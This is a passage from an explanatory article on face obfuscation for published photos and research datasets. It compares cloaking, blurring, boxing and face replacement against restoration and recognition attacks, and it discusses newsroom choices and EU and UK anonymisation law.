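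In *DiffPrivate*, Le and Carlsson call this poisoning, as opposed to evasion, in which the user alters the picture the attacker is trying to identify. They consider poisoning impractical for individuals. One difficulty is that a company that already has a few clear photos of the woman can match her to those.

The more basic objection is that Fawkes calculates its changes against the recognition networks available when the user uploads a photo, and the photo then stays online as it is. In 2021 Radiya-Dixit, Hong, Carlini and Tramèr argued that this leaves users at a permanent disadvantage. A company can keep the photos until a better recogniser comes out, or run the public tool on its own collection and train a network to ignore the changes. Either way, it can recognise people from photos they cloaked years earlier, and they cannot cloak those photos again.

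Tests with adapted attackers support this. Fawkes was the weakest of the ten edits that Hanisch and colleagues tested, even before they retrained a recogniser, and Todt and colleagues class it as highly reversible. But neither test quite reproduces the situation Fawkes's designers had in mind, because the unknown pictures were cloaked too. The appropriate test is what Newton and colleagues called reverse recognition, in which a clear picture is compared with a gallery of altered ones.

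The Fawkes team responded partly by updating the tool. In early 2021 they reported that a change to Microsoft's service had made it less effective, and they then released version 1.0 with stronger protection. They also describe their aim as making large-scale recognition expensive and unreliable, a more modest goal than keeping any one user hidden. According to Todt and colleagues, a later review of such tools led by Wenger lists long-term robustness among the properties a design should have. The team's reply is reasonable for someone who merely dislikes being in commercial databases and may be content to raise a company's costs, but someone who fears arrest needs protection that still works against future recognition software.

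Newer cloaks make larger changes. AMT-GAN and CLIP2Protect add synthetic make-up, but Kashyap and Ali reversed both, among other methods, and at least 75% of people were identifiable afterwards. Le and Carlsson use diffusion models to change the face itself slightly, which they compare to applying a beauty filter. They report that their cloaks survive DiffPure, a technique that removes adversarial changes by adding noise and then cleaning it up, much better than earlier cloaks. This makes DiffPure less useful to an attacker, but the user still has to publish the picture first, and the attacker can adapt afterwards.

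### What it costs to keep the expression, age and pose

A natural-looking picture does not have to be unsafe. Todt and colleagues asked 450 regular users of social media to rate portraits edited in 15 ways, and found no general trade-off between how natural an edit looked and how well it resisted restoration. DeepPrivacy scored above average for naturalness and was among the hardest to reverse. (The participants were not keen on using any of the edits, even though over 60% said they worried about face recognition on social media.)

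Preserving a person's expression and pose is harder than producing a natural face. In *NullFace*, Kung and colleagues compared their method with a program that repaints the whole face, using 1,000 people from each collection. Repainting left 0.0% and 0.1% of people identifiable, against 0.1% and 0.5% for NullFace. But repainting made more than twice the error in head direction and more than one and a half times the error in expression. By these numbers, NullFace preserves pose and expression much better and leaves at most four more people per thousand identifiable. The rates for both methods are naive, so the real loss of privacy may be higher.

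How far a naive test can mislead becomes clear when the results of several studies are side by side. Celona and colleagues checked how often software read the same emotion from the new face as from the original, and measured the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. The last column adds the restoration results from Todt and colleagues for the first two methods and from Rosberg and colleagues, at the looser threshold, for the next two:

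| Method | Same emotion | Similarity to the original | Identified after restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPrivacy | 53% | 0.19 | At most 15% |
| CIAGAN | 57% | 0.18 | At most 15% |
| RiDDLE | 68% | 0.03 | 47% |
| G2Face | 72% | 0.14 | 100% |
| Method of Celona and colleagues | 75% | 0.21 | No figure |

The last column suggests a trade-off, since the methods that keep the expression best are also the easiest to reverse. Without that column, G2Face beats DeepPrivacy on both counts and there seems to be no trade-off. The two sets of restoration figures come from different tests, and four methods are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the difference between filling in a removed face and altering an existing one. DeepPrivacy's 53% may also be less impressive than it sounds, because many celebrities smile in photos and always answering "happy" might score nearly as well.

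Celona and colleagues reached their 75% by extending DeepPrivacy. They gave its network 68 facial points instead of seven, which alone raised the agreement on emotion to 72%, and then copied the original lighting and skin tone onto the result. The average similarity to the original barely rose. However, one recogniser in the tests by Hanisch and colleagues used only the positions of facial points, so 68 accurately copied points could carry some identity that an ordinary recogniser does not detect. A parrot test with that kind of recogniser would show whether they do.

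Kashyap and Ali measured the conflict by varying the strength of the edits. When software could still read age, sex, race and emotion about as well as from the original, at 97% accuracy, recognition of the person stayed around 80%. When the edits were strong enough to prevent a match, accuracy on those traits fell by 40%. Kung and colleagues found something similar in Reverse Personalization. Pushing harder against the original identity made fewer people recognisable, but it also altered expression, gaze and pose and lowered the picture quality.

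Reverse Personalization also lets the user decide which traits to keep. With an instruction to preserve traits, the new faces in tests on CelebA-HQ matched the original's apparent sex 99% of the time and apparent race 87% of the time, and their apparent age differed by less than four years on average. Without the instruction, sex matched 93% of the time and race 61%. Kung and colleagues point out that a patient may want a doctor to see these traits, while an employee may prefer to hide them from coworkers.

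A synthetic face that keeps a person's real traits can help an attacker identify them, even if the new face resembles nobody. Suppose a publisher replaces one guest's face in a photo of a wedding with 80 guests, but keeps the guest's sex and approximate age. If the guests are spread evenly across two sexes and eight age groups, only five of them match.

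## Choosing how to hide people in images that will be published

Picture editors rarely have time to test their newsroom's blur by training a network to identify the people it hides. They can still use published tests to make a sensible choice if they know who might want to identify the people in a picture, what other photos of them exist, how long their identities must stay hidden, and what the picture has to show. Sometimes no edit meets these requirements, and the safest choice is not to publish the picture.

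### Who might look

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, requires organisations to imagine a "motivated intruder" before they release data as anonymous. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* describes this intruder as a reasonably competent person who uses the internet, public records and AI chatbots. The intruder may also question people who know more, or advertise for them to come forward. Examples include investigative journalists, estranged partners and stalkers. If the data is valuable enough, organisations must also consider intruders who have specialist equipment or are willing to break the law.

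An editor has to choose a method with the most dangerous realistic viewer in mind. A box over the face could stop a stranger, who may have only a face search engine, but do nothing against an estranged husband who knows his wife's posture, coat and kitchen. A police force that also filmed a protest can look for the same jacket in its own footage. The person in the picture usually knows best who the most dangerous viewer is. For large groups, the ICO suggests consulting representatives such as trade unions or patient groups.

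### Which photos they have: twenty people at one event

Suppose a newspaper wants to print a photo of 20 people at a private meeting and blacks out all 20 heads. The test by Oh and colleagues in 2016 gives a rough idea of how many of them software could name. Its success rate with every head blacked out was 71.3% when the attacker had labelled photos from the same event and 23.9% when the labelled photos came from other days:

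20 · 0.713 ≈ 14 people

20 · 0.239 ≈ 5 people

The newspaper's edit is the same in both cases, but the results differ because of what the participants and their friends have posted. The editor should therefore search for tagged photos of the meeting before deciding how much to cover. If such photos exist, covering the clothes as well should help a good deal, although Oh and colleagues covered only heads and did not measure the effect of covering clothes.

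An average of five sounds almost tolerable, but the newspaper may have promised anonymity to all 20. If each person's risk is 23.9% and the risks are independent, the probability that the software names nobody correctly is

(1 − 0.239)²⁰ ≈ 0.4%

For a 95% chance of protecting everyone, the risk per person would have to be below about 0.26%. (In practice the risks are linked, since recognising one guest helps with that guest's friends. This makes it somewhat likelier that nobody is named, but it doesn't bring a promise to all 20 within reach.)

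The software in this test also had to name everyone, so it would give the wrong name to about 6 people in the first case and about 15 in the second. Some of those names would belong to people who were never at the meeting.

These rates may not apply to a real newspaper photo. The attacker had about ten labelled photos per person and knew that everyone in the pictures was among a few hundred candidates. In a smaller test that did not link photos, reducing the labelled photos from 10 to 1.25 per person cut accuracy for blacked-out heads by 29% at the same event and by 22% on another day. Reducing the example's figures by these percentages gives about 10 and 4 people instead of 14 and 5. If all 20 people wore the same uniform, the numbers would probably be even lower.

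Other differences favour the attacker. Someone with the guest list has only 20 names to choose from, and current recognition networks are far better than those of 2016. The test also covered the heads in the labelled photos, which an attacker would normally see uncovered. Oh and colleagues expect visible labelled heads to make no difference as long as every unlabelled head is covered, because the software then has nothing to compare them with. If even one head in an unlabelled photo from the meeting were left uncovered, the software could make that comparison.

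### How long the picture has to stay safe

An informant may need protection until a trial is over and a child may need it for life, and restoration software can improve a great deal in that time. Revelio, published in 2025, led to the right name for nearly all of the heavily blurred portraits, while software from 2022 failed on most of them. All the experts anlen and Ivens consulted in 2026 said nobody can guarantee that a blur applied today will still hide someone in the future. This is opinion, but the difference between the 2022 and 2025 results supports it.

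A solid box protects for longer than a blur, because no future software can recover pixels that are not in the file. But the parts of the picture left visible can become more revealing over time. If a guest uploads tagged photos of the meeting five years later, a green dress that identified nobody at publication may identify its wearer. A picture that has to stay safe for decades therefore needs more of the body and background covered than one that has to stay safe for a month.

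anlen and Ivens also ask whether organisations should go back over pictures they have already published. Replacing an old blur with a box does nothing about copies that other people have saved, so it is most worthwhile for pictures that hardly anyone has shared yet.

### What each method protects and what it costs

A picture that only has to prove that a crowd gathered can lose every face in it. One that has to show a prisoner's injuries may need the skin, and an interview may need the speaker's expression. The table compares five options, starting with the one that records least about the person:

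| Method | Evidence for it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Not filming identifying features | Human Rights Watch practice and sound reasoning, but no published test | Works only for new footage, and nobody can recover the missing detail later |
| Solid box over face and body | Covered pixels are gone, and tests show how much visible bodies and clothes reveal | Hides expression and gesture, and can look harsh |
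| Replacing the face, then blurring it | Tests of replacement alone, and one informal trial of the combination | Adds something false to the picture |
| Several kinds of degradation in layers | Expert opinion, and a compression test that gives reason for caution | Takes skill, and nobody knows how much is enough |
| Blur alone | Many tests, most of them unfavourable | Looks familiar and keeps some human presence, but often fails to hide identity |

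In 2024, Human Rights Watch, where Ivens heads open source research, changed how it films people who need anonymity. Its teams used to rely on darkness, blurring or other effects. Now they film people looking away from the camera or from behind an object, or film only a person's shadow, and keep landmarks and other identifying features out of the shot. This also makes the raw footage safer, because soldiers who seize the camera at a checkpoint find no faces on it. However, a walking person's shadow still shows their gait, and their voice may identify them, so it is better to film them seated and alter their voice. The approach also can't help with video that a bystander has already shot.

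For existing pictures, the experts most consistently advised anlen and Ivens to cover everything identifying, including bodies, tattoos, licence plates and buildings, with solid blocks of colour.

anlen and Ivens take the drawbacks of boxes seriously. They write that even a blurred face gives a human presence to the atrocities that human rights groups report, and that black squares may weaken the groups' ability to create empathy and bring about change. A blur also lets readers follow what is happening without drawing attention to the edit. These are reasonable concerns from people who publish such pictures, but they cite no test of how audiences react, and they accept that audiences might get used to boxes. Black rectangles are already appearing in prominent places, such as the photos from the Jeffrey Epstein files that the US Department of Justice released.

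Hiding people in an image can make it less useful as evidence. An organisation can limit this loss more easily if it keeps an encrypted original for courts and investigators, though this works better in a well-protected archive than on a phone in a war zone.

It is also possible to get the look of a blur without leaving any of the face in the picture. The editor first fills the area with a fixed colour and then blurs the filled area, which softens its edges. Let s be everything outside the covered area and r any colour or random numbers that the editor adds. The published picture p is then

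p = g(s, r)

where g stands for all the editing steps. The original face does not appear on the right-hand side, so no software can learn more about it from p than from the surroundings alone. The same reasoning works for any edit that somebody could have made from a copy with the face already deleted. (The fill colour must not be an average of the face, which would give away the skin tone, and a box drawn tightly around the head gives away its outline.)

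Replacing a face and then blurring the new one can also pass this test. Anyone who undoes the blur should find the new face, not the original. This approach, which anlen and Ivens call more experimental, works if the software generates the new face without using the original. If the software only alters the original face, blurring the result may not remove all traces of it.

anlen and Ivens tried the method on footage of a child crying in an ambulance, using a commercial editing program's tool for filling in a selected area. The result looked like an older man screaming in pain. Nobody would identify the child from that, but it would be a serious misrepresentation of what happened in the ambulance. They also worry that an organisation known to generate faces may lose its credibility as a source of evidence, that the new face might resemble a real person, and that sensitive pictures might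 end up in an AI company's training data. For evidence of abuse, a box is the more honest choice because viewers can see that something is missing.

Layered degradation means blurring the face and also shrinking the picture, compressing it heavily, adding noise and extending the edit to the hair, neck and shoulders. The experts told anlen and Ivens that layering matters more than the strength of any single edit. They are partly right, because shrinking a picture permanently discards detail, and extending the edit removes clues that blurring the face alone leaves visible. But an attacker who can run the whole sequence on other photos can train a model on the results, just as they could with a single edit. JPEG compression, for example, lost most of its protection against Revelio once Zhai and colleagues trained Revelio on compressed pictures.

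For video, anlen and Ivens mention a blur that varies over space and time, to stop clues from building up across frames. No published test supports this, and varying an edit from frame to frame can have the opposite effect. Suppose each frame gets fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 25 grey levels. If software can line up the face in 100 frames, or four seconds of ordinary video, averaging them reduces the noise to

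25 / √100 = 2.5 levels

Combining video frames can leave a tenth of the noise in any single frame. Blurring the same face in different ways also gives an attacker several measurements of it. A box that covers the head in every frame avoids the problem, as long as someone checks that it never slips.

Blur alone is still acceptable when being recognised would be merely unwelcome, as for passers-by behind a television reporter. Even strong blur is a poor choice for anyone who could lose their job, freedom or life if recognised.

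### Whether to publish at all

anlen and Ivens now publish pictures only for a clear and defensible reason, and give priority to those with real value as evidence. That is their own policy, without any test behind it, but it addresses a weakness in how many organisations work. When blurring is the routine, nobody has to ask whether the report needs the picture. If a written description would tell readers the same thing, the people in the picture carry a risk for nothing.

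If the likely viewer knows the person well, the clothes and room are recognisable, and the story makes no sense without those details, no edit will both protect the person and keep the story. The organisation can give the picture privately to investigators instead of publishing it. It should also consider strangers, because a half-hidden face encourages them to guess who it is, as in the case of the gun shop owner in Missouri.

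anlen and Ivens suggest asking AI tools what would help them identify somebody in a picture. This is a cheap way to find a forgotten street sign or school badge, provided that the picture does not go to a company that might keep it. Any clue the tool finds is worth removing. If it finds none, that proves little, since an attacker may have better software and a folder of other photos.

### When an obfuscated picture is legally anonymous

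The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK version both cover personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A photo of a person relates to that person, so the legal status of an obfuscated photo depends on whether anyone can still identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used". The assessment must take account of cost, time, the technology available and how it is developing.

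The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, explains how to apply this test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026). Public consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), so the final text may differ. The likelihood of identification must be insignificant in reality, but it need not be zero. Following the EU's top court, the EDPB accepts that a method of identification might not count if it is impossible, takes disproportionate effort or is illegal.

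A person can be identified without a name if they can be distinguished from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. In one of the EDPB's examples, several people in a street wear black suits and several walk dogs, but only one does both, and that combination identifies the person. By this reasoning, a protester whose face is covered by a box may be identifiable if police can match their jacket across pictures.

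Publishers also have little legal basis for assuming that viewers are harmless. Anyone can obtain a picture that is freely available online, and the EDPB's list of possible identifiers includes friends, neighbours, investigative journalists, criminals and foreign intelligence agencies. The EDPB cautions against relying on "lack of motivation", since motives are hard to prove and can change. A legal ban on identifying people offers little protection against those who will ignore it, and a contractual ban does not count as a legal ban. The EDPB adds that most known techniques for identifying people in data already run on ordinary hardware and that AI will probably make them cheaper.

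Under this standard, it would be hard to defend a blurred face as anonymous if the person has many photos online. A small box over the face is not necessarily better, because the face is only one way to identify someone. The EDPB does not specify how large a blur kernel must be, or how low recognition accuracy must fall, for a picture to count as anonymous.

Whether an uncertain match counts as identification is less clear. The EDPB says that a technique succeeds even if it identifies only one person in a large dataset. But in another of its examples, an attacker correctly infers one employee's salary and cannot tell which of many inferences is correct, and the EDPB does not count this as a success. The ICO also excludes educated guesses. In the example of the 20 people, a publisher might therefore argue that 5 correct names among 15 wrong ones identify nobody. This argument fails if the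 attacker can tell the correct matches from the wrong ones. One way is to require several recognisers to agree on a name, as the mugshot test did with ten.

### What the Court of Justice decided in 2025

The same picture can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The leading case is EDPS v SRB, which concerned written comments rather than images. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names. Some of the people complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. They took their complaints to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions.

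The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on 4 September 2025 that data with the names replaced by codes is not always personal data for everyone who holds it, because the codes may prevent a recipient from identifying anybody (summarised in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). But the SRB still had to inform commenters of who would receive their comments. The Court assessed that duty from the SRB's position when it collected the comments, and the SRB knew who had written them. The Court set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back.

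The judgment, as reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, sets two conditions for treating such data as anonymous when Deloitte holds them. Deloitte must be unable to undo the protective measures, and the measures must also stop it from identifying people in other ways, such as by cross-checking with other information. The case arose under the rules for EU institutions, but the Court reads their definition of personal data the same way as the GDPR's.

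Applied to pictures, this could help a hospital that sends cropped photos showing only skin conditions to a laboratory with no access to patients. The photos may be anonymous for the laboratory but still personal data for the hospital, which has the originals. It helps much less with publication, since the readers may include the patient's family. The second condition is also harder to meet with photographs than with coded comments, because people can cross-check clothes, tattoos and rooms.

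The European Commission has since proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would change the definition of personal data. In February, EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject that change, arguing that it would significantly narrow the definition and go against the Court's case law. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition and still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

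The UK's ICO published its anonymisation guidance on 28 March 2025, according to RPC's *ICO publishes new guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*, and put it under review after Parliament passed a new data law that June. The ICO asks whether the risk of identification is "sufficiently remote" and expects a very robust approach to public release, because a publisher can rarely take data back. Its older advice on surveillance video, *Governance (post-deployment)*, last updated in January 2024, still lists blurring alongside masking and solid fill as ways to hide third parties. That advice is mainly for organisations answering requests for footage, and the ICO warns in it that posting footage online will usually be inappropriate, so a publisher should not read it as approval of blur.

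A picture that fails the legal test for anonymity may still be legal to publish if the publisher has a lawful reason, and the law makes allowance for journalism and freedom of expression. According to the EDPB, the publisher should not describe people as anonymous when somebody can still identify them. The EDPB also wants organisations to record how they tested their anonymisation, and considers it good practice to repeat the assessment from time to time. If identification becomes realistic later, the data counts as personal again.

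### Datasets for research

The choice for a research dataset depends on whether the research needs the faces. ImageNet, a large collection of photos for training and testing image recognition, mostly has categories such as animals and household objects, and people often appear in the pictures only by chance. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021), Yang, Yau and colleagues tested how hiding those faces affects recognition accuracy. When they trained recognition networks on the obfuscated pictures, overall accuracy fell only slightly. The loss was larger for some objects that people hold or wear close to the face, such as harmonicas and masks.

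That result does not cover research on faces themselves. Celona and colleagues point out that masking, blurring and pixelation make faces unsuitable for work on expression, head pose or lighting. These methods would remove what a researcher needs to study pain in patients' faces. A researcher developing software to recognise chairs loses almost nothing when faces are hidden, and can probably use solid boxes, which leaves little reason to choose blur.

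Large datasets are harder to protect than single pictures because even a low error rate exposes many people. If software misses 1% of the 100,000 faces it has to cover, 1,000 remain visible. By the EDPB's standard, a dataset is anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for every person in it. If a few people remain identifiable and nobody separates their pictures from the others, the whole collection counts as personal data.

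The EDPB's draft also proposes three checks: whether the data contains a unique record of a person, whether anyone can link it to other data, and whether anyone can infer something specific about a person from it. All the photos known to show the same person form one record. Almost any photo is unique in its details, so a collection of photos will usually fail the first check. Failing it does not by itself make the data personal, but the researchers then have to work out whether the photos could identify anyone. Ten photos of one person in different places give an attacker more to link than ten photos of ten people. Removing the labels that connect one person's photos can therefore help, but it won't be enough if the clothes or background still connect them.

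When the research needs real faces, the organisation can offer controlled access to the images instead of publishing them. The ICO notes that releasing data to a defined group may raise fewer difficulties than public release, especially if the organisation keeps control over who can use the data and how. Vetted researchers could work with the images on a secure system without downloading them. This makes it harder for outsiders to check the results, but it lets the organisation withdraw access if a better attack appears.
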